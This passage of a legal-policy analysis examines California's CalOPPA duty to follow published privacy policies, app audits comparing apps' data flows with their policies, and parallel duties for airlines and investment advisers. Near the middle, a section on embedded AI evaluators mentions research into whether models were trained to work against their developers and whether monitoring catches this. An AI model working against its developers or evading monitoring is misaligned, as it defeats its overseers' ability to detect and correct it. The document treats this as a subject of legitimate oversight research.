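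By 2000, four years before CalOPPA took effect, 97 per cent of the busiest sites had a privacy policy, so the act can account for at most the last three percentage points in that group. It could have had a larger effect among ordinary sites, since 38 per cent of the random sample still had no full policy.

Privacy policies probably improved further before the act. The Progress and Freedom Foundation (2002), a Washington think tank, hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to repeat the FTC's survey in December 2001. Sites' policies had become more prominent and more complete, according to a summary by the American government's International Information Programs (2002). The foundation opposed new privacy laws, as CBS News' *Internet Privacy Improves A Bit* pointed out, so it had a reason to emphasise good news.

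The threat of legislation may explain much of the early rise. *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2020) attributes the adoption of policies on many popular sites to the 1998 federal law on children's privacy and the prospect of further regulation. The FTC had also told Congress that it would give the industry more time to regulate itself but would keep checking its progress. Companies therefore had a reason to post policies years before any state required most of them to.

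Later counts give reason to doubt that the prediction of near-universal posting holds beyond busy commercial sites. Amos and colleagues examined 5.2 million archived homepages of English-language websites, and their software found no link to a privacy policy on 45 per cent of them. They checked 100 of those pages by hand and found that the software had missed a link on only four. Some of the pages predate CalOPPA, and others belong to foreign sites or to sites that collect no personal data, so the figure does not measure how many operators broke the law.

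None of these studies isolates CalOPPA's effect. The act covers almost any commercial site with Californian users, so researchers have few unaffected American sites for comparison. A before-and-after study would need many policies from around July 2004, but 79 per cent of the policies that Amos and colleagues collected date from 2010 or later.

Posting more privacy policies does not necessarily make customers better informed, either. FTC commissioner Thomas Leary warned in his statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that people might assume a site protected them well merely because it mentioned privacy.

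### What sites write about the listed subjects

CalOPPA's list of required contents is a better test of the act's influence, because adding an item to the list should produce new text in policies. The 2013 amendment on Do Not Track signals took effect in January 2014. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, found that mentions of Do Not Track in policies increased from 2014, although engineers had proposed the signal in 2009. By 2021 the term appeared in almost 32 per cent of the policies in her collection.

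California's amendment probably explains why so many companies began to state that they ignored a browser setting, though Wagner does not attribute the change to it. In almost every policy that mentioned the signal, the company stated that its site did not honour it. The amendment allows this answer, which leaves nothing to enforce. Fear of enforcement may not have shaped the answer, however. Very few sites had honoured the signal before the amendment, so the disclosures may simply have been accurate.

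Since 2004 CalOPPA has also required policies to describe how the operator tells users about material changes. Wagner's software found a statement about changes in only 73 per cent of policies from 2021. The software misses some statements, and the act may not cover some of the sites, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many operators neglect an easy requirement.

Privacy policies that address changes to their terms often promise users little. Of these policies, 34 per cent said the company would announce changes in the policy itself, where only people who reread it would see them. Another 37 per cent promised a notice on the website, and 22 per cent promised to contact users personally. All three promises satisfy CalOPPA, though personal contact is the most useful to customers and the easiest for a company to fail to provide.

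### Longer and harder to read

The best-known estimate of how long it takes to read privacy policies comes from McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008). They examined the policies of the 75 most popular websites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, according to Out-Law News. The average policy had about 2,500 words and would take ten minutes to read at their assumed speed of 250 words a minute. They estimated that an American visited 1,462 websites a year and would need 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, to read every policy once, according to ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*.

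Policies have since grown longer. Amos and colleagues collected 1,071,488 policies from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old versions of web pages. The policies came from more than 130,000 websites that had ranked among the world's 100,000 most visited at some time between 2009 and 2019, with at most one version per site from each half-year. After removing duplicates and other unsuitable pages, they found that the median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019, an increase of 74 per cent.

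Wagner collected fewer policies, 56,416 from 2,181 sites, but mostly from more popular sites. The mean length in her collection rose from 1,146 words in 2000 to 4,191 in March 2021, or about 17 minutes of reading. Microsoft's policy, the longest, would take more than two and a half hours. Her figures are higher partly because a few very long policies raise a mean more than a median, and partly because her software followed links from short summaries to the full text.

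Both studies found that privacy policies had become harder to read. Amos and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The median rose from 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019, or from the end of high school to the start of college. Wagner used the Flesch Reading Ease score, on which lower numbers mean harder text. The average fell from 37 in 2001 to 31 in 2021. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45, and fewer than 7 per cent of the privacy policies from 2021 would have met that standard.

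The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact scores. Wagner's policies from 2018 averaged 32.2, while another researcher's sample from the top million sites that year averaged 39.8. That difference is larger than the whole decline Wagner measured over 20 years, and it may come from the choice of sites or from the software that counts syllables and sentences.

CalOPPA cannot have caused all of the growth in length. An earlier study by George Milne and colleagues, which Amos and colleagues summarise, found that policies were already becoming longer and harder to read between 2001 and 2003. Data practices also became more complicated in these years, and other laws required new disclosures.

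### Why a harder policy may be a better one

Length and reading grade are poor measures of what a company has promised. The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses only the length of sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Suppose an online shop is choosing between two sentences for its policy:

- "We may keep data as long as we need it."
- "We delete your purchase history and delivery address 90 days after your last order."

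The first sentence has 10 words and 11 syllables, which gives a grade of about 1.3, a level meant to suit a six-year-old. The second has 14 words and 25 syllables, for a grade of about 10.9. The first scores better on both length and reading grade, but it tells customers almost nothing and the shop could hardly break it, while the second includes a date that a prosecutor can check.

A company can lengthen its policy by replacing one general sentence about sharing data with a list of 12 recipients, which makes the policy easier to enforce, or by adding 12 exceptions, which makes it harder to enforce. A word count can't distinguish between these changes. In 2000, the FTC recognised a similar tension between full, accurate disclosures and short ones that people might read, and recommended a summary followed by the details.

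The studies of length and readability are therefore strong evidence that privacy policies fail as notices to consumers. Few people will spend 17 minutes reading a college-level text before buying a pair of shoes. But the compliance duty still works if customers don't read the policy, as long as an employee, a journalist or a prosecutor does. Difficult wording would weaken the duty only if it also made a promise's meaning unclear.

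### Measuring vague words

In *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (2016), Joel Reidenberg and colleagues developed a way to measure how vague a privacy policy is. They sorted vague terms into four categories: conditions such as "as necessary", generalisations such as "typically", words of possibility such as "may", and indefinite quantities such as "certain". They asked people to compare pairs of statements containing different combinations of these terms, and used the answers to estimate how vague each combination seemed. They could then use these estimates to score a policy based on the wording of its statements.

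The promise "we delete data after 90 days" contains no vague terms, while "we may delete certain data as necessary" contains three, each of which gives the company a defence. It could argue that it never said it would delete anything, that these were not the data it meant, or that deletion was not necessary. Measuring vagueness is therefore more useful than a reading grade for judging whether a policy contains promises that a compliance law could enforce. But it doesn't show how important those promises are, and a policy could be precise about trivial details and vague about everything else.

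The larger collections offer cruder evidence. Amos and colleagues found that the share of policies containing the phrase "may include" rose by 24 percentage points between its lowest and highest levels, and the share containing "may collect" rose by 22. They suggested that policies might be becoming more ambiguous but left the question to future research. Part of the increase may be due to length, because a longer policy is more likely to contain any common phrase.

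Wagner avoids that problem by counting the sentences that contain at least one word from a published list of words that obscure meaning, such as "significant" and "mainly". The share of such sentences rose steadily and reached 72 per cent in 2021. Sentences also grew about 0.2 words longer each year, which would raise the share somewhat even if the writing had become no vaguer. A listed word can also be harmless in context.

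Wagner also found that the share of policies stating that the site gave identifiable personal information to outside parties fell from 61 to 48 per cent between 2009 and 2021. Over the same period, the share that mentioned sharing without specifying whether the information was identifiable rose from 42 to 45 per cent. She concluded that companies were describing their sharing less clearly, but not necessarily sharing less. The increase is small, so this is weak evidence of a general trend.

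Together, these counts modestly support the prediction that policies would grow longer or vaguer, but they do not show that the compliance duty was the cause. FTC staff complained of confusing policies in 2000, before California had such a duty. One site said it would not sell or rent user information to anyone, then listed many circumstances in which it might give information to business partners and sponsors. Another told customers who didn't want their data shared that it would do its "best to honor" their request. Companies already faced deception claims over false promises, so their lawyers had a reason to qualify the wording before CalOPPA gave them another.

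### Seals, guidelines and competition

Commercial pressure could also make companies promise more. The FTC's 2000 report cited a survey in which 57 per cent of internet users had decided not to use or buy from a shopping site because they were unsure what it would do with their information. Some companies responded by joining a privacy seal programme, which let them display a badge if they adopted certain practices and accepted monitoring.

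Sites with a seal had fuller policies. The FTC checked whether each site that collected identifying data at least partly addressed four subjects: notice, customers' choices about how their data was used, access to it, and security. In the random sample, 52 per cent of the sites with a seal covered all four, compared with 20 per cent of all sites that collected such data. But only 27 sites had a seal, and the data tables in *Privacy Online* give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Companies with good policies may also have been more likely to apply for a seal. About half of the sites with a seal still failed the test, even though a single sentence about security was enough to get credit for that subject.

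Such programmes did not spread much further among ordinary websites. Amos and colleagues found that references to the two main seal providers, TRUSTe and the Better Business Bureau, stayed about as common over the following years. References to the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group for online advertisers, roughly quadrupled in ten years.

In *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (2016), the legal scholar Florencia Marotta-Wurgler examined nearly 250 policies and found that they generally fell well short of the FTC's voluntary guidelines. Neither the guidelines nor competition seems to have held companies to a minimum standard for what their policies promised, although some companies promised more than the law required.

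### After Europe tightened the rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest large test of stricter rules on what privacy policies must contain. Since May 2018 it has required companies to tell people, among other things, why they use personal data, who receives it, and how long they will keep it or how they decide that. Of these three, CalOPPA requires companies to disclose only who receives the data. The GDPR also restricts what companies may do with data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, so its effects do not come only from its disclosure requirements.

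Most websites already had a privacy policy before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Martin Degeling and colleagues tracked more than 6,000 websites across the EU and found that about 84 per cent had a policy afterwards, an increase of just under 5 per cent, according to Wagner. The larger change was in the length of existing policies, which rose from an average of 2,145 words in 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 in May, according to figures that Amos and colleagues and Wagner quote from the study.

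Policies that mentioned the GDPR by name grew the most. In Wagner's collection, they grew by 928 words between March and June 2018, while the others grew by 159. She found a similar difference when California's CCPA took effect in 2020. Policies that mentioned the CCPA grew by 1,104 words in six months, while the others became slightly shorter. Companies chose whether to mention each law, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how many words the law added. But the timing and size of the differences make it very likely that new disclosure rules lengthen policies.

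Studies disagree about whether the added text was more precise. Thomas Linden and colleagues compared policies from 2016 and 2019 on a similar number of sites. According to Amos and colleagues, they found that the later policies covered more of the expected subjects and generally made more specific disclosures. Wagner found that after the GDPR, policies mentioned specific security measures, such as encrypted transfer, less often and described their security in general terms more often.

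Both findings could be right, because companies may have written more precisely about subjects on the GDPR's list and more loosely about others. The list covers purposes, recipients and storage periods, but does not require companies to describe their ordinary security measures to customers. If this explanation is right, a demanding content list can prevent some of the vagueness that the incentive theory predicts, but only on the subjects it names. That would be a reason to prefer New York's requirement that AI developers describe ten subjects "in detail" to California's milder wording, though regulators would still have to enforce it. Wagner's data cannot be used to test the idea on storage periods, the subject of the shop's 90-day promise, because her software did not identify statements about them reliably enough.

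Companies also limited some of the new text to the people the new laws protected. The share of policies with a passage specifically about Europeans rose from 37 to 56 per cent after the GDPR, and the share with one about Californians rose from 34 to 54 per cent after the CCPA. A policy may therefore contain a long list of rights, none of which apply to a customer in Ohio.

### How often the promises change

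Companies often revise their policies. Wagner found that between 2005 and 2017, about a fifth of sites changed at least one sentence in a typical month. In mid-2018 the proportion rose above 40 per cent. Many of these edits must be trivial, but they complicate enforcement, because a prosecutor has to establish which version was in force when the company broke it.

Researchers have begun to study how companies, including AI companies, edit their privacy policies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examines 74 successive privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 providers of AI language models in five countries. The researchers extracted more than 3,000 sentence-level changes and matched them with industry events. They also found that the providers' disclosures varied by region.

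Comparing successive versions of a policy is a better way to study companies' duty to follow what they publish than counting words. It could show whether a company deleted a promise shortly before doing what the promise forbade, or replaced "will" with "may" after a regulator sued a competitor. Doing this for a million policies would once have required a great many law students. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) proposes a quantitative framework for analysing corporate privacy policies at scale, and is part of a growing literature that uses language models for such work. Researchers could use a model that reliably separates promises from reservations of rights to count the enforceable commitments companies make each year, which no one has yet done for any of the large collections.

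## Audits of what companies do against what they say

Researchers can often check, without a company's help, whether it keeps the promises about data sharing in its policy, because an app has to send the data over a network and anyone who controls the phone can record what the app sends. Researchers have automated these checks and run them on thousands of apps at a time.

### One app, step by step

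Furby BOOM! was an Android game with more than 10 million downloads. Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested it and 13,795 other apps with PoliCheck, a tool that compares an app's behaviour with its privacy policy. The test worked as follows:

1. Software searched the game's policy for sentences about collecting or sharing data. It found one stating that the company's apps "do not send the device ID or IP address" to the company or any third party, and reduced it to short claims such as "third party, does not collect, device ID".
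2. A program tapped and swiped at random through the game on a modified Android phone, which recorded the data that the game read and sent. The game sent the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the handset, to an address at unity3d.com.
3. The researchers' list of internet addresses matched this one to Unity, the company that makes the software the game runs on.
4. PoliCheck looked up both terms in its tables of categories. Unity is a third party and an IMEI is a device ID, so the policy ruled out the transfer. No other sentence allowed it, and PoliCheck recorded an "incorrect disclosure".

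PoliCheck sorted all 45,603 transfers it observed into five categories. The last column below applies CalOPPA's compliance duty to each.

| Category | What the policy contains | Transfers | Breach of the compliance duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A sentence naming this data and this recipient | 223 | No |
| Vague | Only broader terms, such as "third parties" | 25,578 | No |
| Omitted | Nothing about the transfer | 14,409 | Not clearly |
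| Ambiguous | Sentences that allow it and sentences that rule it out | 3,463 | Arguable |
| Incorrect | A sentence ruling it out | 1,930 | Yes, if the company was at fault as the act requires |

A company that transfers data in a way its policy does not mention has not done anything the policy forbids. The policy may still lack something CalOPPA requires it to include, but the company can fix that by adding a sentence. In the Delta case, California argued that undisclosed collection also violates the posted policy, but no court ruled on that argument.

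The study's headline figure, 42.4 per cent, is the share of apps with at least one omission or contradiction. Only 719 apps, or 5.2 per cent, made a transfer that their policy ruled out, though another count in the same paper gives 788. Quoting the headline figure as the share of companies breaking their promises overstates that share about eightfold.

The study also supports the prediction that companies avoid precise promises. Vague wording covered more than half of the data transfers, while sentences that named both the data and the recipient covered only 0.5 per cent. About 80 per cent of the apps with vague wording about third parties sent data to four companies or fewer, so their developers could easily have named them. Andow and colleagues could not tell whether the developers were vague on purpose or did not know what their apps shared.

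### How often the software is wrong

The researchers checked 153 of PoliCheck's results by reading the policies behind them. It was right about 35 of 38 contradictions, but only 18 of 25 omissions. To identify an omission, the software has to understand the whole policy, while a single sentence can be enough to establish a contradiction. In some of the cases it got wrong, the policy did cover the transfer, but in language so convoluted that the researchers struggled to follow it themselves.

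The researchers checked how the software read the text, and a court might read it differently. The games publisher Nazara promised not to "sell or rent" personal information for marketing without users' consent. PoliCheck counted 75 of the 95 transfers from Nazara's games as contradictions, many of them to advertising companies. Nazara could argue that sending an advertiser an identifier is not selling it, or that users had consented. The researchers did not establish whether users had consented.

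Many contradictions also depend on whether a device number is personal information, which trade groups and California's attorney general disagreed about. Of the contradictions involving the three most common recipients, 63 per cent were based on a statement that third parties do not collect "personally identifiable information".

*PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) found that 14 per cent of 11,430 app policies contradicted themselves. Some denied collecting personal data and then listed names or email addresses among the data collected, according to TechRadar's *Android app privacy policies contain contradictions about data collection*. Such a contradiction does not by itself breach a duty to follow published policies, since the company's conduct may match one of the conflicting statements.

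Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the software. Bui (2021) reported that 95 per cent of the contradictions found by a new tool were real, compared with 19 per cent for an earlier method. Some errors come from conditional statements. For example, software may treat "we do not share your location" and "we share your location when you use the map" as contradictory, while a person would read the second as an exception to the first.

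### A million apps

The largest audit, *MAPS* (Zimmeck, Story and colleagues, 2019), covered 1,035,853 free apps in Google's store in April and May 2018. Its system analysed the apps' code without running them, which let it process about 2,000 an hour. To analyse the privacy policies, the team trained software on 350 policies that legal experts had labelled by hand. The software classified each passage by the type of data, who collects it, and whether the passage affirms or denies the practice. *Natural Language Processing for Mobile App Privacy Compliance* (Story, Zimmeck and colleagues) describes some of the software's mistakes. It misclassified "co-location facility" as a reference to users' location, and did not recognise "clear gifs" as a name for web trackers.

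Of the apps that Zimmeck and colleagues studied, 49.1 per cent had no link to a privacy policy, six years after the app stores' agreement with Kamala Harris. The average app had 2.89 "potential compliance issues", counted whenever an app accessed data without a policy that disclosed it. The count therefore includes both apps that broke a promise and apps that made none, so it cannot show how many breached a duty to follow their own policies.

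Reading code also shows that an app can access data, but not whether it sends the data anywhere. When the researchers compared the system's results with manual tests of 100 apps, its flags for undisclosed third-party access were correct 96 per cent of the time for device identifiers but only 29 per cent of the time for phone numbers.

Recently updated apps were more likely to have a policy, but they also had more potential issues because they accessed more kinds of data. Posting a policy therefore did not ensure that it covered what the app did.

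*On The Ridiculousness of Notice and Consent* (Okoyomon, Samarin and colleagues, 2019) used recorded transmissions from 68,051 apps and searched their policies for fixed phrases, but gave no overall error rate for the search. It found that 10.5 per cent of the apps sent identifiers to outside companies that their policies never mentioned, which is an omission. Of the 9,424 apps that sent identifiers without standard encryption, 2,680 had policies promising to protect data, which is closer to a broken promise. A prosecutor would still have to show that a promise of "commercially reasonable" security includes encryption, though the FTC's security cases would help.

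More recent tools use language models to read the policies. In *PoliGraph*, Cui, Trimananda and colleagues (2022) present a version that prompts a language model to extract claims, and report that it covers more of the text than their earlier method. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) applies automated reasoning to violations of the GDPR's consent rules, so it tests companies against a statute instead of their own promises. The largest comparisons of apps with their own policies still appear to be those from 2019 to 2021. Better language models make reading policies easier and more accurate, but an audit still requires observing what the app does.

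### From a mismatch to a legal case

A recording can prove that one version of an app sent certain data to a certain address on a certain day. A prosecutor using CalOPPA would also need the policy in force that day and evidence of fault. Fault is hard to prove because the code that sends the data often comes from an advertising or analytics company, and the developer may not know what it collects. But Zimmeck and colleagues found that the ten most common of these outside services all required developers to obtain users' consent to the data processing. A developer that accepted those terms and never checked what the code collected would have trouble denying negligence.

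None of these studies reports an enforcement action based on its findings. Zimmeck's group came closest when it worked with FTC staff on nine popular children's apps. Its system flagged 60 practices, and manual tests confirmed 47, rejected 10 and left 3 unresolved. One app had a one-line policy denying that it collected or disclosed any personal information, although third-party code in the app accessed device identifiers. The researchers noted that a case under the federal children's privacy law would also need evidence that the data had left the phone.

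Andow and colleagues cite the FTC's earlier actions against Snapchat and the app developer Goldenshores as precedents for cases over mismatches between what companies do and what they say. Regulators therefore had legal grounds to act and long lists of suspected violators, but no known case came from those lists.

The audits give a rough idea of how many breaches go unpunished. If about 92 per cent of the contradictions PoliCheck found were real, as in the manual check, roughly 660 of the 13,796 apps broke their own policies. Even if lawyers rejected half, more than 300 would remain, compared with two known charges under CalOPPA's compliance duty in 22 years. Some developers may have lacked the fault the law requires or had no Californian users, but the gap is too large to be explained by widespread compliance.

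These methods also miss many breaches. General Motors and DoorDash passed on customer data that they already held, and recording a customer's phone would not have revealed this. A recording also would not show whether the online shop kept its promise to delete data after 90 days.

### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

App audits work because a phone's owner can observe the data an app sends, thousands of developers describe the same few types of data in their policies, and software can repeat the test with little effort. *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (2021), for example, analysed 7,741 versions of 350 apps. By contrast, SB 53's framework requirement covers only a few large developers, whose promises differ and mostly concern work inside the company.

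| Promise in a frontier AI framework | What outsiders can observe | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report with each new model | Whether the report appeared on time | The publication date |
| Make the public model refuse to help with weapons | How the model answers test requests | Repeated tests |
| Have an outside laboratory review weapons tests before release | Only what the developer or laboratory discloses | The dates on the review and the release approval |
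| Protect model weights from theft | Little, unless a theft becomes public | An inspection of the security systems |
| Monitor models used inside the company | Almost nothing | Internal logs |
| Let a safety committee block a release | Almost nothing | Minutes and interviews with staff |

Tests of the public model come closest to an app audit, but they usually show how the model behaves rather than whether the developer followed its procedures. If testers get a model to explain how to make a pathogen, the developer may have skipped its promised tests, or it may have run them all and missed the problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, on how hard it is to generalize from a test to other settings. An auditor with access to the records could much more easily determine whether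 a developer ran a test than whether the test was any good.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of the checks that outsiders can do on apps require inside access at frontier AI companies. Whistleblowers, European regulators and, from 2028, Illinois's auditors can do some of them. The newest option in 2026 is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside a company with access to its staff, unreleased models and internal records.

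Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Outside researchers have also investigated particular incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic will fund the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Illinois rules on auditors' independence will not cover voluntary arrangements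 like this one.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. It will examine several questions, including whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether monitoring would detect such behaviour. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

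Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI released a model before an outside laboratory had finished its review. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report the refusal but not the breach. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi praised the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

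The companies and evaluators have also disagreed about who controls publication. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

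Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

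Even with full access, these evaluators would not be compliance auditors. OpenAI describes the first assessments as focusing on alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo could confirm everything OpenAI claims about its models' behaviour without checking whether the company kept its promises about outside reviews or the security of its model weights. An evaluator might come across a broken promise of that kind, but it is not assigned to look for one.

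## The same duty in other industries

California prosecutors have brought only two known charges under CalOPPA's compliance duty in 22 years. This may be because a duty to follow one's own policy is hard to enforce in any industry, because of something particular to privacy, or because California left enforcement to general prosecutors. Airlines, investment advisers, food manufacturers and, in Britain, online platforms have similar duties, and the enforcement records in those industries help to distinguish between these explanations.

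### Airline customer service plans

American airlines have had to follow their own customer service plans since April 2010. The Department of Transportation's original rule resembled CalOPPA. It required airlines to adopt a plan, publish it and audit their own compliance, but set no minimum standards for what the plan had to promise (Federal Register, 2009). The duty applied without those standards for about 16 months, until *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections* (2011) added them and extended the duty to foreign airlines.

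The current rule, in the eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, lists 14 subjects. Most repeat what other federal rules require, such as paying refunds and compensating passengers bumped from a full flight. A few set standards of their own. For example, an airline must let customers who book at least a week ahead hold a fare, or cancel without penalty, for 24 hours.

The last subject is much closer to CalOPPA's content list. The rule requires an airline to identify "the services it provides" to passengers after cancellations and missed connections, without requiring any particular service. An airline could presumably write that it provides none, but if it promises a hotel room, it must provide one.

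No official approves an airline's plan before it takes effect. Each airline audits its own compliance with its plan every year and must show the results to the department on request. The department can also investigate an airline and penalise it for failing to follow its plan.

### What the department penalised

The Department of Transportation's *Customer Service Plans* page lists six enforcement orders from 2012 to 2023 and omits at least three others. Nine is a small number of orders, but the rule covers far fewer companies than CalOPPA does.

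Most of these orders did not depend on an airline's own promises. Air India paid $80,000 in 2012 after failing to post its plans and a link to its fees, according to the Department of Transportation's *Air India, Limited 2012-5-4*. In its *Consent Order* (2015) against American Airlines, in a case involving a group of 11 passengers, the department found that the airline had broken the federal rule on overbooked flights and that the same conduct also violated its plan. The department used this reasoning again in 2016, when Southwest paid $40,000 over notices about overbooking and lost baggage, according to the department's summary of the order.

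A later case came closer to enforcing a promise for its own sake. American merged its refund system with that of US Airways and fell behind on refunds in early 2015. Its plan promised refunds within seven business days for both credit card and cash purchases. Federal rules set the same deadline for credit cards but allowed 20 business days for cash. The Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2017) imposed a $250,000 penalty and found that American had failed to adhere to its commitment. But the department based that finding on late credit card refunds, which also broke a separate federal rule. It made no finding about late cash refunds, which would have broken only the promise.

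The department's largest case also relied mainly on other law. Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, affecting over two million passengers. The Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) assessed a penalty of $140 million for the way Southwest treated them. It rests on three findings:

| What the department found | Legal basis |
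|---|---|
| The call centre failed hundreds of thousands of customers. | The general federal ban on unfair and deceptive airline practices |
| More than a million passengers did not receive prompt notice of changes to their flights. | A separate rule on flight notifications, and the general ban |
| Thousands of passengers received late or improper refunds. | The customer service plan rule "and/or" the general ban |

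The department cited the plan rule only in its refund finding, and there it cited the minimum standard for refunds. It did not identify any voluntary promise that Southwest had broken. Southwest denied violating any of these laws and argued that it owed no refund until a customer supplied accurate information.

The penalty was also smaller than it sounds. Southwest was to pay $35 million in cash, and the rest was credit for frequent flyer points it had already given passengers and vouchers it would give to later passengers. The Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) cancelled the last $11 million of cash because Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its operations centre and become more punctual. The Treasury received $24 million, about 17 per cent of the headline figure.

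However, the department's 2023 settlement did require Southwest to add a voucher programme to its plan, promising at least $75 to passengers who arrived three or more hours late for reasons within the airline's control. California's attorney general could seek similar terms in a settlement with an AI developer.

### How breaches of the plans come to light

Airline passengers usually know when something has gone wrong. The Department of Transportation received 77,656 complaints about air travel in 2022, nearly a third of them about flight problems, according to its *Airline Passenger Rights* (2024).

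The Southwest investigation began with complaints, but the department also audited records at the company's headquarters in Dallas. It found that Southwest reused booking codes and had matched some of them to the wrong passengers, which led it to reject valid refund requests. Passengers could tell that their refunds hadn't arrived, but finding the cause and the other people affected required access to the records.

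Breaches are even easier to prove when a plan has to contain a number. A related rule requires airlines to promise not to keep domestic passengers on a parked aircraft for more than three hours without a chance to get off, except for safety or air traffic control reasons. The consumer group Flyersrights.org wanted the department to approve these plans as well as set minimum standards, because it feared that airlines would choose lax standards. Congress made the department's approval mandatory in 2012.

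The department has imposed larger penalties for breaking the three-hour promise than it did in most of the customer service cases. American Eagle paid $900,000 in 2011, according to the Department of Transportation's *American Eagle Airlines, Inc. 2011-11-13*. The department's *Consent Order* (2016) found that American had broken the promise on 27 flights, 20 of them at Charlotte on a single day. The precise limit surely made the promise easier to enforce, though passengers trapped on an aircraft also suffer more than those waiting for a refund.

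### Promises that no rule required

A regulator can press companies to improve their policies even when it has no minimum standard to enforce, as the US Department of Transportation did with airlines' promises about cancelled flights. In 2022 it reviewed airlines' customer service plans and found that they did not guarantee adequate services, even when the airline was at fault. It urged airlines to promise more and published a comparison of their commitments online.

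By December 2024 the ten largest American airlines all guaranteed meals and free rebooking on their own flights after long delays or cancellations within their control. Nine also guaranteed a hotel for overnight disruptions, but none guaranteed cash compensation.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the incentive theory, in which companies avoid any enforceable promise that the law doesn't require. Passengers could compare the promises before buying a ticket, so a generous promise might attract customers. Airlines also had a reason to placate the department, which was considering mandatory compensation rules that the airlines estimated would cost them at least $5 billion a year.

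The Department of Transportation abandoned the idea in *Airline Passenger Rights; Withdrawal* (2025). Consumer groups had objected that airlines could delete voluntary promises whenever they liked. At the time of the withdrawal, in November 2025, the large airlines still had the promises in their plans, and the number that guaranteed credits, vouchers or frequent flyer miles had risen from three to four. It was too soon to tell whether the promises would outlast the threat of regulation.

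The promises had practical effects even without a penalty. Southwest improved its plan in September 2022, three months before its mass cancellations, so stranded passengers could claim for meals, hotels and ground transport. It eventually paid more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the plan, since refunds were compulsory anyway and Southwest said it paid well beyond what it had promised.

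A regulator that interprets such promises can also narrow them. Airlines promise meals and hotels when a disruption is within their control, and the Department of Transportation decides which disruptions qualify. After a computer failure grounded thousands of Delta flights in July 2024, the department told airlines that it considered the disruption controllable. In December 2025, after an urgent safety order required repairs to certain Airbus computers, the department announced in *Airline Customer Service Commitments for Controllable Flight Disruptions* (2025) that it would not act against airlines that withheld promised services because of those repairs.

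From 19 October 2026, a new federal rule removes ten causes of delay, including urgent unscheduled maintenance, from the category that airlines report as their own fault. The rule changes how airlines report delays, so an airline that wrote "we provide a hotel after maintenance problems" is still bound by that sentence until it edits its plan, though the Department of Transportation seems unlikely to enforce it. Crowell & Moring's *DOT Final Rule Narrows Airline Delay and Cancellation Reporting Obligation* (2026) therefore goes a little far in advising airlines that their plans no longer oblige them to provide meals or hotels in these cases.

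### Investment advisers

Since October 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required investment advisers registered with it to adopt and implement written compliance policies. Under SEC Rule 206(4)-7, these policies must be "reasonably designed to prevent" violations of the Investment Advisers Act, the main federal law on advisers' business, but the rule doesn't list the subjects they must cover. A policy that permits illegal trading doesn't meet that standard, even if the adviser's staff follow it faithfully.

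Advisers must review their policies every year and appoint a chief compliance officer, but they do not have to publish the policies or have them approved. SEC examiners can inspect an adviser without suspecting a violation, and around 2020 they examined roughly 15 per cent of registered advisers each year.

The SEC can penalise a careless failure to follow a policy even if no client loses money. In November 2022 Goldman Sachs Asset Management agreed to pay $4 million over its research for funds that it marketed as environmentally and socially responsible. Its policy required staff to complete a questionnaire about a company before choosing its shares, but the SEC found that staff had completed many questionnaires afterwards, and that one product had lacked a written research policy for more than a year. Goldman settled without admitting or denying the findings.

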